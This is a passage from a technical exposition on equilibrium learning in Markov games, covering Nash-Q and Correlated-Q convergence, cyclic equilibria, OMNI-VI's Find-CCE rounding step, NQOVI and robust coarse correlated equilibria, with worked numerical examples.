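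Both conditions restore the non-expansion. At a global optimum, each player's equilibrium value is the maximum of their table. For saddle points, take equilibria σ and σ′ of two tables that differ by at most δ. In the first table, player i's payoff does not fall if the others switch from σ to σ′. Moving to the second table then lowers that payoff by at most δ. If player i then switches to their own part of σ′, the payoff cannot fall further, because σ′ is a Nash equilibrium of the second table. The value therefore falls by at most δ, and the same argument with the tables swapped shows that it rises by at most δ.

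It is not enough for each stage game to have either a saddle point or a global optimum. When giving has a cost, "both keep" is a saddle point, and when giving earns a bonus, "both give" is a global optimum. The value jumps when the game switches from one case to the other. The payoff tables in Bowling's counterexample switch type in the same way, and he strengthened the assumptions to repair the proof.

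The restriction is severe in practice. Bowling and Veloso object that nobody can predict whether the stage games will keep satisfying it, because those games depend on estimates that change throughout learning. Hu and Wellman's own experiments used two versions of a game in which two players move around a small grid, and the stage games violated the conditions in both. Learning still always converged in the first version, which has a single equilibrium Q-function, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Multiple equilibria are a likely cause of the failures, but two games are too few to establish this.

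Multiple equilibria also create a coordination problem. Bowling and Veloso explain that players cannot wait until learning is over to select an equilibrium, because the one they select in a state determines that state's value, which changes the equilibria of the states leading to it. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Correlated-Q

In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed Correlated-Q, which instead uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, found by linear programming. They tried four selection rules, which in Chicken lead to the following payoffs:

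| Selection rule | What it maximises | Payoffs in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total payoff | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | Payoff of the worst-off player | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Plutocratic | Payoff of the best-off player | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Dictatorial | Payoff of one chosen player (here the row player) | 7, 2 |

A fixed rule lets several learners agree on an equilibrium, but no rule removes the jump in the giving game.

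In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report that the method learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard test bed of Markov games, including grid games. They prove convergence only for certain variants, and only in zero-sum and common-interest games, the two classes in which the equilibrium value can reduce to a minimax or a maximum, respectively. The experiments show that the method can succeed without a contraction, but they do not establish when it will.

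### Games in which value iteration cycles

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that value iteration can fail, which does not follow from the missing contraction alone. Their proof uses the two-state game that Hansen and Nie recall. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The player choosing can keep, which leaves the game in its current state, or send, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

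| State and action | Next state | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 1, send | 2 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, keep | 2 | 3, 1 |
| State 2, send | 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium without randomisation, because player 2 prefers to send when player 1 sends and keep when player 1 keeps, while player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

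The Q-values of that equilibrium do not reveal these probabilities. Player 1's Q-values in state 1 are 4 for keeping and 4 for sending, and player 2's in state 2 are also 4 and 4. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium. For this game, changing four of the rewards by 0.25 produces one:

| State and action | Rewards in the second game | Q-values in both games |
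|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| State 1, send | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, keep | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In the second game's only stationary equilibrium, both players send with probability 1/2. State 2 is worth 5 to player 1, compared with 16/3 in the first game. In a single-player problem, Q-values are enough, because any way of breaking a tie gives the same total. Here player 2 is indifferent in state 2, but player 1 gets 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing the state values as well might help. It does in this example, because state 2 is worth 7 − 4q to player 1 if player 2 sends with probability q, so a value of 16/3 implies q = 5/12.

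This game also weakens the objection that near-ties are rare, because when a player must randomise in a stationary equilibrium, that player's Q-values are exactly tied. Even the slightest error in those values makes the player play one action with certainty, and the other player's value jumps.

Value iteration starting from zero never converges in this game. The players' preferred actions repeat every five rounds: player 1's in state 1 are keep, send, send, keep, keep, and player 2's in state 2 are keep, keep, send, send, keep. A different equilibrium concept or selection rule would not change this, because only one player chooses in each state.

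Zinkevich and colleagues instead proposed cyclic equilibria, in which the players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies and no player can gain by deviating at any stage. The rotation depends only on the time step, whereas a punishment strategy depends on what the players did earlier. Playing the five policies above in reverse order gives such an equilibrium. Once the values have settled into their cycle, player 1 expects between 5.19 and 6.82 in state 1, and player 2 expects between 4.28 and 4.71 in state 2, depending on the stage. The stationary equilibrium gives each player only 4 in those states.

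They proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every game of this type. More generally, the possible values are bounded, so value iteration must eventually come close to a set of values it has produced before. If the values after some round are within d of those k rounds earlier, the last k policies form an approximate cyclic equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than dγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. But this argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds or the length of the cycle.

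Zinkevich and colleagues found that these failures also occur in randomly generated games with the same discount factor. In the turn-taking games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of cases. It usually found a stationary equilibrium. In nearly half of the games where it didn't, no deterministic stationary equilibrium existed, and in the rest, one existed but value iteration missed it. When both players chose at once, with ten states and three actions each, there were 26% of games in which none of the eight methods tested reached a stationary equilibrium, while the utilitarian rule found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of games.

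*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes from these results and the PPAD-hardness of computing stationary CCEs that dynamic programming methods, such as value iteration, have no counterpart in general-sum sequential games. This conclusion is fair for stationary policies, but too broad if it also covers policies that depend on time, since backward induction still solves a known game with a last step.

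Another option is to avoid selecting a single value. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) keeps a set of possible value lists for each state. Each update uses future values from the current sets and keeps every list that some plan can achieve without giving any player a reason to disobey. Those future values may depend on what the mediator recommended and what the players did, so the method can include rewards for obedience and punishments for deviation. The convergence argument uses monotonicity instead of a contraction, since larger input sets never produce smaller output sets. However, the algorithm has to store and update whole sets of values instead of one number per player and state.

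## How Find-CCE makes learning provable

An algorithm that learns a game from data uses estimated values to compute further estimates, which is hard to analyse when small changes in payoffs can make equilibrium values jump. Xie and colleagues proved that one such algorithm, OMNI-VI (Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration), still learns two-player zero-sum Markov games. The true values of these games do not jump, but the algorithm's uncertainty about the payoffs turns each stage game into a general-sum game, whose equilibrium values can. A short subroutine, Find-CCE, handles this by rounding the estimates before solving the stage game.

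### The learning problem

A central controller chooses both players' actions for K episodes of H steps, or T = KH steps in total. It starts without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and player 2's reward is the negative of player 1's, so all Q-values below are player 1's.

The aim is to find two independent policies, π for player 1 and ν for player 2, that are close to a Nash equilibrium. Xie and colleagues measure how close they are by the duality gap, which is the most player 1 could earn against ν minus the least player 1 could earn when playing π. The gap equals the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, so it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

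There may be infinitely many states, so the controller cannot estimate every Q-value separately. OMNI-VI therefore assumes a linear Markov game. Each state s and joint action a has a known feature vector φ(s, a), a list of d numbers with length at most 1. The reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θ and the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where θ and μ are unknown and may differ between steps. For any function V of the next state,

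r(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·w, with w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′).

The controller only has to estimate the d entries of w. The linear model holds even if V jumps from one state to the next, so unstable equilibrium values do not invalidate it, but they do make it harder to prove that the estimate of w is accurate.

### Two payoff tables from one zero-sum game

Before each episode, OMNI-VI works backwards from step H. At step h, it collects the transitions that it saw at that step in earlier episodes. Episode τ supplies a feature vector φ(τ), a reward r(τ) and a next state s′(τ). The regression target is the reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. Ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus the squared length of w, gives

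w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(τ) [r(τ) + V(s′(τ))], with Λ = I + Σ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ,

where both sums run over earlier episodes.

OMNI-VI does this twice, once with an upper estimate V⁺ of the next state's value and once with a lower estimate V⁻. It then widens the results by a bonus:

Q⁺(s, a) = w⁺·φ(s, a) + β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

Q⁻(s, a) = w⁻·φ(s, a) − β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

with both cut off at −H and H. The factor β is of order dH, apart from logarithms. If the players have met the same feature vector of length 1 n times and nothing else, its bonus is β/√(n + 1), so the interval between Q⁻ and Q⁺ narrows with experience.

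To explore well, each player should be optimistic about untried actions. Player 1's payoff in the stage game is therefore the upper bound, Q⁺. Player 2 wants to keep player 1's payoff low, so player 2's payoff is the negative of the lower bound, −Q⁻. These payoffs add up to Q⁺ − Q⁻, the width of the interval, instead of zero, so the stage game is general-sum until the controller knows every payoff exactly.

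Suppose that the data place player 1's true Q-values in the following intervals:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1 to 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 to 1 | 1 |

If each player solved a zero-sum game of their own, the resulting upper bound could be invalid. Player 1 would use only the upper ends and choose Bottom, which guarantees 1. Player 2 would use only the lower ends and choose Left, which holds player 1 to −1. The upper end at (Bottom, Left) is 1, but player 1 might earn 2 by playing Top against Left. The two choices come from different tables, so Bottom need not be a good reply to Left.

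In the general-sum game, player 2's payoffs for Left and Right are 1 and 0 if player 1 chooses Top, and 1 and −1 if player 1 chooses Bottom. Left is therefore dominant for player 2, and Top is player 1's best reply to it when the upper ends of the intervals are used as payoffs. The only CCE is (Top, Left), whose interval runs from −1 to 2. This interval is valid and is the widest in the table, so playing the equilibrium produces data where the controller's estimates are most uncertain.

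### Why any CCE will do

Let σ be a CCE of the stage game in state s, and let ν be the distribution of player 2's action under σ. OMNI-VI sets V⁺(s) to the average of Q⁺ under σ. By the CCE inequality for player 1,

V⁺(s) = Σ σ(a) Q⁺(s, a) ≥ Σ ν(a₂) Q⁺(s, (a₁′, a₂)) for every action a₁′.

If Q⁺ is at least the true Q-value of player 1's best response to player 2's policy, then V⁺(s) is at least the value of that best response. Similarly, the inequality for player 2 shows that V⁻(s) is at most the value player 1 is guaranteed by following their part of σ.

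These bounds carry back to the previous step. The regression targets there contain V⁺, which is an upper bound, and the bonus covers the regression error, so the new Q⁺ is an upper bound too. At the first step, the duality gap is at most V⁺ − V⁻, which the controller can compute.

The argument uses only the CCE inequalities, so OMNI-VI does not have to compute a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. During learning, the two players draw their actions jointly from σ. In the final output, each player draws independently from their own marginal of σ. The bound on the duality gap applies to these independent policies, so CCEs of general-sum stage games yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum Markov game.

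This does not extend to every way of approximating Q-values. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) points out that the method needs "optimistic closure", meaning that the algorithm's function class must include the function that takes the highest plausible value at every entry. This holds for tables and for linear Markov games, but it can fail for richer classes. In an example based on rock-paper-scissors, the plausible payoff tables are the true one and six copies of it, each with one entry moved 0.1 further from zero. No choice of tables from this set, combined with independent policies, satisfies both players' optimism conditions.

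### Reusing data with a new target

It remains to show that the bonus covers the regression error. For a fixed function V, this is a standard result. The noise in each target is the difference between V at the observed next state and its expected value given the history. This noise has mean zero conditional on the history, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and the weighted total error is of order H√(d log K) with high probability.

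But OMNI-VI computes V⁺ before episode k from the data of all earlier episodes, and then applies it to next states from those same episodes. V⁺ is therefore not a fixed function, and it may fit chance patterns in the data.

As an extreme example, suppose the next state is equally likely to be any of a million states, and the controller has observed 100 transitions. A function that equals 1 at the observed states and 0 elsewhere averages 1 over the data, but its true average is at most 0.0001. Nothing in OMNI-VI steers it toward such a function, but a proof has to rule it out. Collecting fresh data for every new V⁺ would avoid the problem, but would require discarding the old data each time.

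The usual remedy is a bound that holds simultaneously for every function the algorithm might use. If there are N such functions and the bound fails for each with probability at most p/N, then by a union bound the probability that it fails for at least one is at most p. Large errors are exponentially unlikely, so covering all N functions raises the error bound only to about H√(d log K + log N).

OMNI-VI could end up with infinitely many functions, so N must be the size of an ε-cover. Every function is within ε of one in the cover, and its error is therefore close to that function's error. A Q-function here depends on a vector w with d entries and a matrix A = β²Λ⁻¹ with d² entries:

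Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) ± √(φ(s, a)ᵀ A φ(s, a)), cut off at −H and H.

Xie and colleagues prove that a cover of these functions needs at most

2 (1 + 8H√(dk)/ε)ᵈ (1 + 8β²√d/ε²)^(d²)

members in episode k. This number can be enormous, but its logarithm is only of order d², apart from logarithmic factors. With log N of order d², the error bound becomes about dH, which is why β has that size.

### Close Q-functions with distant values

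The regression targets contain state values, so the proof needs a cover of the value functions V⁺ and V⁻. In single-player problems and zero-sum games, a cover of the Q-functions provides one, because the maximum and the minimax value are non-expansions. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022), which learns zero-sum games from a fixed dataset, relies on this property. So does a version of OMNI-VI that controls only player 1. This version has one payoff table per state, which it solves as a zero-sum game, and its guarantee is of the same order without rounding.

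The two tables of the ordinary version do not allow this. The giving game with a cost of 0.01, whose value jumps when the cost turns into a bonus, can arise from uncertainty about a zero-sum game. It corresponds to these intervals for player 1's true payoff:

| | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | −0.99 to 0.99 | −1 to −0.01 |
| **Keep** | 0.01 to 1 | 0 |

Player 1's payoffs are the upper ends of the intervals, and player 2's are the lower ends with the sign reversed. In the only CCE, both players keep, so V⁺ and V⁻ are both 0. If giving earns a bonus of 0.01 instead of costing 0.01, no end of any interval moves by more than 0.02. But both players now give, and the state's interval runs from −1.01 to 1.01.

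With infinitely many states, such jumps can make a finite cover of the value functions impossible. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the estimated cost of giving in state s is s − w, where w is a parameter. The payoffs are linear in the features, and changing w to w′ moves them by only |w − w′|. In the CCE, both players give in states below w and keep in states above it, so the value is at least 1 below w and 0 above. The value functions for two different parameters, however close, therefore differ by at least 1 at every state between them. No single function can be less than 1/2 away from both, so a cover with resolution finer than 1/2 would need a separate function for each of the infinitely many values of w.

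Even turn-based games have a version of this problem. Suppose player 1 alone chooses between two actions, one with an interval from 0.9 to 1 and the other from −0.5 to 1.01. Player 1 picks the second because its upper end is higher, so V⁻ is −0.5. If that upper end falls to 0.99, player 1 switches to the first action. V⁺ falls by only 0.01, but V⁻ rises by 1.4, because the algorithm uses the table of upper values to choose the action and then also evaluates that action in the table of lower values. OMNI-VI therefore keeps the rounding in its turn-based version, even though the solver there only needs to find a maximum or a minimum.

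### Find-CCE line by line

Xie and colleagues solve the problem by putting the cover into the algorithm itself. For a state s, Find-CCE does the following:

1. It takes the functions Q⁺ and Q⁻, the state s and a resolution ε.
2. It replaces Q⁺ and Q⁻ with R⁺ and R⁻ from a fixed ε-cover, each within ε of the original for every state and joint action.
3. It finds a CCE σ of the matrix game at s in which player 1's payoffs are R⁺(s, a) and player 2's are −R⁻(s, a).
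4. It returns σ.

OMNI-VI then goes back to the unrounded Q-values and sets

V⁺(s) = Σ σ(a) Q⁺(s, a) and V⁻(s) = Σ σ(a) Q⁻(s, a).

Each member of the cover in line 2 is a function over all states, not a payoff table for a single state. Find-CCE rounds the parameters w and A, and the same rounded parameters determine the stage game at every state. Rounding each state's table separately would also keep every table close to the original, but it would allow far too many policies. With a million states and only two possible tables in each, there could be 2^1,000,000 combinations. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of states, so the bound would be useless for an infinite state space.

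Line 3 needs a fixed rule for choosing among several CCEs. If the solver could return different CCEs for the same rounded game, a finite set of games would no longer imply a finite set of policies. Any rule works as long as it always returns the same CCE for the same rounded game.

Rounding changes each payoff in the stage game by at most ε, so the policy σ, which is an exact CCE of the rounded game, is a 2ε-approximate CCE of the unrounded one.

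Rounding can add up to 2ε to the error in each of the upper and lower bounds at each step. By the first step, each bound is off by at most 2(H + 1)ε. Xie and colleagues choose ε = 1/(KH), so rounding adds at most 8/K to the bound on the duality gap in each episode, and at most 8 over all K episodes, however large K is.

### Finitely many policies

If the ε-cover has N members, Find-CCE can pick at most N² pairs (R⁺, R⁻). Because the solver follows a fixed rule, each pair determines one policy for all states and one rounded value function, Σ σ(a) R⁺(s, a). The list of possible functions does not depend on the data, so the standard bound applies to each function, and a union bound extends it to all of them.

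The function V⁺ that OMNI-VI uses may not be on the list, because it is computed from the unrounded Q⁺. But some function on the list uses the same σ, so the two differ by at most ε in every state. This changes the error for each past transition by at most 2ε. There are fewer than K past transitions and ε = 1/(KH), so the total change is below 2/H, which is negligible next to the main error of order dH.

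Without rounding, this last step would fail, because two nearby pairs of Q-functions could lead to different equilibria, and V⁺ could then be far from every function on the list.

The equilibrium value can still jump after rounding. In the example with states between 0 and 1, suppose Find-CCE rounds w down to a multiple of 0.05. If w is 0.52, the rounded value is 0.50, so the players give in states below 0.50 and keep in states above it. In the states between 0.50 and 0.52, a player could gain up to 0.02 by giving, since the unrounded estimate still contains a small bonus there. If w falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the rounded value drops from 0.50 to 0.45. The players then stop giving in the states between 0.45 and 0.50, and the value of those states falls by about 1.

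A tiny change in the data can still trigger a jump, but w can now take only 21 rounded values, so there are at most 21 possible policies instead of infinitely many. The proof only requires that this number be finite. Find-CCE does not help if the goal is for two similar runs to return similar policies.

### Rounding a vector of four numbers

The cover is far too large to store. With d = 10, H = 10, K = 100,000, a failure probability of 1%, and the unspecified constant in β set to 1, the bound on the number of functions is about 10^1,983. The error bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 4,600. Halving ε would raise the logarithm by about 146, or 3%, so the proof can use a very fine resolution.

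*Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021) states that OMNI-VI must maintain this cover and so needs memory exponential in d. Xie and colleagues had already avoided storing the cover by rounding each parameter separately, which finds one member without listing the others.

Suppose that d = 4 and the rounded vector must lie within 0.1 of the original. A grid step of 0.1/√4 = 0.05 is small enough, because four errors of at most 0.05 have a combined length of at most 0.1. Moving each entry towards zero until it reaches a multiple of 0.05 gives, for example:

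| Entry | Original | Rounded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The length of the error vector is √0.0023, or about 0.048. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so w·φ(s, a) changes by no more than 0.048 for any state and action, however many states there are. If entries lie between −1 and 1, each coordinate has 41 possible values, so the grid contains 41⁴ = 2,825,761 vectors, and the algorithm found the right one with four small calculations.

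The matrix A needs a finer grid because it appears under a square root. Raising the number under the root from 0 to 0.01 raises the bonus from 0 to 0.1. The rounded matrix must therefore lie within 0.1² = 0.01 of the original so that the bonus changes by at most 0.1. With 16 entries, this requires a grid step of 0.01/√16 = 0.0025. If rounding makes the number under the root negative, the algorithm can treat it as zero. Together, the two roundings change the Q-function by at most 0.2.

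The vector has d entries and the matrix has d², so rounding them takes time of order d². This kind of grid is somewhat larger than the smallest possible cover, but the difference affects only logarithmic factors in the final bound.

Solving the stage games takes much more work. OMNI-VI needs V⁺ only in the states it has visited, but it changes its estimates before every episode, so it has to re-solve the stage games at all the earlier next states. Over the whole run, that is about HK²/2 matrix games, or 50 billion for H = 10 and K = 100,000. This is polynomial in H and K, as Xie and colleagues promise, but hardly practical.

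### How much data the guarantee requires

The bound on the total duality gap follows from adding up the bonuses. For the actions the players take, the width Q⁺ − Q⁻ is at most the expected width V⁺ − V⁻ at the next step plus four bonuses. The widths at the first step therefore add up, over all episodes, to at most four times the sum of all the bonuses, apart from random fluctuations of order H√T. A feature vector's bonus shrinks each time the players meet it, so the square roots in the bonuses sum to at most about H√(dK). Multiplying by β, which is about dH, gives

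dH · H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T).

Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total duality gap over K episodes is at most of this order, up to logarithmic factors. The average gap per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

The controller returns a single pair of policies, taken from the episode with the smallest V⁺ − V⁻ at the start. It can compute this width for every episode, and the smallest width is no larger than the average. If the starting state is fixed, the returned pair has a duality gap of at most η after about d³H⁵/η² steps, or d³H⁴/η² episodes. Halving η takes four times as much data, and doubling d takes eight times as much.

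The guarantee adds no information for short runs, because the duality gap of any pair of policies is at most 2H, so the total over K episodes never exceeds 2T anyway. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound √(d³H³T) is smaller than 2T only when T exceeds d³H³/4, which is 250,000 steps when d = H = 10 and 250 billion when d = H = 100. Xie and colleagues wanted a bound that does not depend on the number of states or actions and grows only polynomially with d and H, and this one meets both conditions.

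No algorithm can improve much on OMNI-VI's dependence on T. Xie and colleagues derive lower bounds of order H√(dT) and d√T from known results for single-player problems. Chen and colleagues later proved a stronger lower bound, dH√T, for a related class of games and argue that it also holds for linear Markov games. OMNI-VI's bound is larger than this by a factor of √(dH). The extra √d comes from the covering argument, because the regression error for one fixed function would be about √d·H instead of dH. A bonus based on the variance of the next state's value might remove the extra √H.

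*The Power of Exploiter* reduces the dependence on d. Its algorithm also learns zero-sum games, but it trains a second player to exploit the first one's weaknesses. If rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, this algorithm needs about d²H²/η² episodes, while OMNI-VI needs about d³H²/η². However, it has to optimise over a set of plausible Q-functions, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general. OMNI-VI remains useful because all of its steps take polynomial time.

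### Why tables of states do not need rounding

With finitely many states, a value function is a list of numbers, one per state. A proof can cover all such lists directly, whatever rule the algorithm uses to compute them. For 1,000 states with values between −10 and 10, a grid with spacing 0.002 puts every value within 0.001 of a grid point. The grid has about 10,000 points per state, so the cover contains about 10,000^1,000 lists, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 9,200.

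The cover includes every possible list of values, so the proof works even when a small change in payoffs makes the values jump. The cover is used only in the proof, so the algorithm can solve its original stage games. But the logarithm of the cover's size grows in proportion to the number of states, so this method cannot replace Find-CCE when the number of states is huge or infinite.

In the tabular case, Xie and colleagues also mention leave-one-out techniques, which remove the dependence between the value function and the data without a uniform bound over all functions. They did not see how to extend these techniques to linear features.

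### Does the algorithm have to round?

Xie and colleagues left open whether the rounding is necessary or a cleverer proof could avoid it. Later work has not settled this for linear Markov games.

Several algorithms keep the rounding. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and followers respond to their immediate rewards. It rounds the leader's Q-function in the same way before solving each stage game, also with ε = 1/(KH), and obtains a bound of the same order, √(d³H³T). The paper explains that the usual covering argument relies on players always choosing the single best action, so it fails when equilibria are mixed. Zheng and Lin apply the rounding to games with more than two players.

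Chen and colleagues show that rounding can be unnecessary under a different model, the linear mixture Markov game. Its transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions of the current state, the joint action and the next state. The d unknown weights don't depend on the value function, so their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, can pair each past transition with the value function it was using at the time. It computed that function before it saw the transition, so the noise has mean zero and the proof needs no cover. The stage games still combine upper and lower bounds, but Nash-UCRL finds an approximate CCE of each without rounding.

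In a linear Markov game, by contrast, the unknown μ describes the whole distribution over next states, and each new value function requires a new w, so OMNI-VI has to reuse old transitions with new targets. Neither model contains the other, so Nash-UCRL resolves the question only for its own class of games. In that class, when d is at least H and T is at least d⁴H², its bound is of order dH√T, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, Nash-UCRL's features involve a sum over all possible next states, which is easy to compute only for some feature maps.

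*Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) uses a cover of the value functions in its analysis and bounds the logarithm of the cover's size by a term of order d², the same order as for Q-functions. Such a bound cannot hold for every rule that selects equilibria of general-sum stage games, because the value functions in the example with states between 0 and 1 have no finite cover. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) avoids the issue by using a different equilibrium, which is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs.

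A uniform bound can exist without a cover, so the missing cover does not prove that rounding is necessary. On n observed states, the policies in that example can produce only n + 1 different patterns of giving and keeping, and a count of this kind is enough for a uniform bound when the samples are independent. In OMNI-VI the samples are dependent, because earlier observations affect the players' actions and therefore which states they see next. A proof without rounding would have to handle that dependence for every stage game that might arise. A proof that rounding is necessary would need a linear Markov game in which the unrounded algorithm fails, and the instability of the CCE alone does not provide one.

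## Find-CCE with many players and uncertain dynamics

OMNI-VI has to solve general-sum stage games only because the controller doesn't know the payoffs exactly. When n players each have their own rewards, the stage games are general-sum even if every payoff is known, so equilibrium values can jump at any stage of learning. NQOVI, an algorithm for linear Markov games of this kind, solves the stage games without rounding. The more recent DR-CCE-LSI uses Find-CCE and also accounts for errors in the transition probabilities.

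### One optimistic table per player

Pedro Cisneros-Velarde and Sanmi Koyejo introduced NQOVI (Nash Q-learning with optimistic value iteration) in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*. For each player, NQOVI estimates a weight vector by ridge regression and adds the same kind of bonus as OMNI-VI, with β again of order dH. The n optimistic Q-functions form the stage game. NQOVI computes a Nash equilibrium of this game and uses the players' expected payoffs at that equilibrium as regression targets one step earlier.

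The regret is the sum of the equilibrium gaps over K episodes. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo give a bound of order √(d³H⁵K), so the average gap falls to η after about d³H⁵/η² episodes. With a single player, the algorithm reduces to a standard method whose regret is of order √(d³H⁴K). The proof for many players gives a sharper bound than the stated one, √(d³H⁴K) + √(d²H⁵K), which matches the single-player order unless H exceeds d. Unlike Hu and Wellman's original analysis, this one does not require global optima or saddle points, because it bounds the average gap without requiring the policies to converge.

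The main practical obstacle is computing the equilibria. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* objects that NQOVI needs a Nash equilibrium of every stage game in every episode, which is intractable in general. However, the proof that the estimates stay optimistic requires only that no player can gain by committing to an action. A CCE also meets this condition, so a linear program could replace the Nash solver if a CCE of the Markov game is good enough.

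### A cover that holds the other players still

NQOVI reuses old data with new targets, so its proof needs a cover of the value functions. For player i, it considers functions of the form

V(s) = max Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the maximum runs over player i's actions aᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, this is player i's value. The proof then compares two such functions with different Qᵢ but the same π₋ᵢ. A maximum is a non-expansion, so a cover of the Q-functions also covers these value functions.

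During learning, though, π₋ᵢ comes from the equilibrium of the estimated stage game, so it changes with the estimates. In the earlier example, where giving lowers the giver's payoff by s − w in state s, replacing w with w′ changes player 1's best payoff by at most |w − w′| if player 2's policy stays fixed. If the solver also recomputes player 2's policy, player 1's value changes by about 1 in every state between w and w′.

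The proof therefore does not address the instability. The regret bound may still hold, but the proof does not establish it for stage games whose equilibria change discontinuously with the payoffs. By comparison, *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) uses a cover whose size includes the number of possible policies as a factor.

Rounding the Q-functions before solving would fill the gap. The n weight vectors and the shared matrix together have nd + d² entries, so the regression error would be of order H√(nd + d²), which is still about dH unless there are more players than features.

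### Judging a plan by the worst dynamics

Players who learn in a simulator may later act in a world with different transition probabilities. Zheng and Lin therefore look for a plan that is an equilibrium when each player assumes the transition probabilities that are worst for them. They assume that the d entries of every feature vector are non-negative and sum to one. The next state then follows a mixture of d unknown distributions μ₁, …, μ_d, weighted by the entries of the feature vector.

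Player i has an uncertainty level σᵢ between 0 and 1, and considers every model in which each μⱼ differs from its counterpart in the simulator by at most σᵢ in total variation distance. In other words, up to a share σᵢ of each distribution's probability may move to other states. Let Lᵢ(π) be player i's lowest expected total reward under policy π in any of these models. A joint policy π is a robust CCE if

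Lᵢ(π) ≥ Lᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every alternative policy πᵢ′ and every starting state. If all σᵢ are zero, this is an ordinary CCE from every starting state.

The worst-case model is chosen separately for each side of the inequality and for each player, so there may be no single environment in which all players receive their robust values. A player may also follow the plan even though deviating would give a higher payoff under the true transitions, because the deviation's worst-case payoff is lower.

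### States that the simulator never shows

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn a robust CCE in every game. Zheng and Lin prove this with two games that look identical in the simulator, where players in a good state always move to another good state. In both games, under the worst model, they move to a bad state with probability σ.

In the bad state, each player chooses action 1 or 2, and their choices determine each player's chance of winning a final reward of 1. In the first game, player 1 wins with probability, say, 0.9 under (1, 1), 0.1 under (2, 2), and 0.5 under the other two combinations. Player 1 should then choose 1 and player 2 should choose 2. In the second game, the probabilities for (1, 1) and (2, 2) are swapped, so both players should do the opposite. The simulator never visits the bad state, so the players cannot tell from the data which game they are in. With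 these numbers, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.2σ per episode in one of the two games. Chaining copies of the example gives a lower bound of order σHK. This bound is linear in K, so the average gap does not shrink as the players complete more episodes.

Zheng and Lin avoid the problem by assuming that the lowest robust value at every step is zero, for every player and policy. One way to satisfy this assumption is to add a fail state that gives zero reward and that players can never leave. They argue that many applications already have such a state, since soldiers may die, patients may not survive treatment and computer game players may lose a round.

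The worst model then moves probability to the fail state, whose value is known. Suppose that one of the distributions μⱼ leads to states worth 0, 4 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 5. If σ = 0.1, the worst model takes 0.1 from the best state, and the average falls to 4. If σ = 0.4, it takes all 0.3 from the best state and 0.1 from the next, which leaves 1.6. In general, the worst average is

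max {Σ μⱼ(s′) min(V(s′), α) − σα},

where the maximum runs over caps α. For σ = 0.4, the best cap is 4, which gives 0.8 · 4 − 0.4 · 4 = 1.6.

Each step's robust value includes at most 1 − σ times the highest value at the next step. (Zheng and Lin print this factor as σ in one proposition, but their supporting lemma implies 1 − σ.) With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust value is therefore at most 1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² + …, which is below 1/σ. Over 100 steps with σ = 0.1, no robust value exceeds 10.

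Adding a fail state leaves ordinary values unchanged but changes which plans are robust. In the worst model for each of the two games above, the players now go to the fail state instead of the bad state, so their behaviour in the bad state no longer affects their robust values. The assumption therefore makes learning possible without exploring the bad state, but the players would still not know what to do if they reached it in the real world.

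### Regressions, bonuses and n rounded tables

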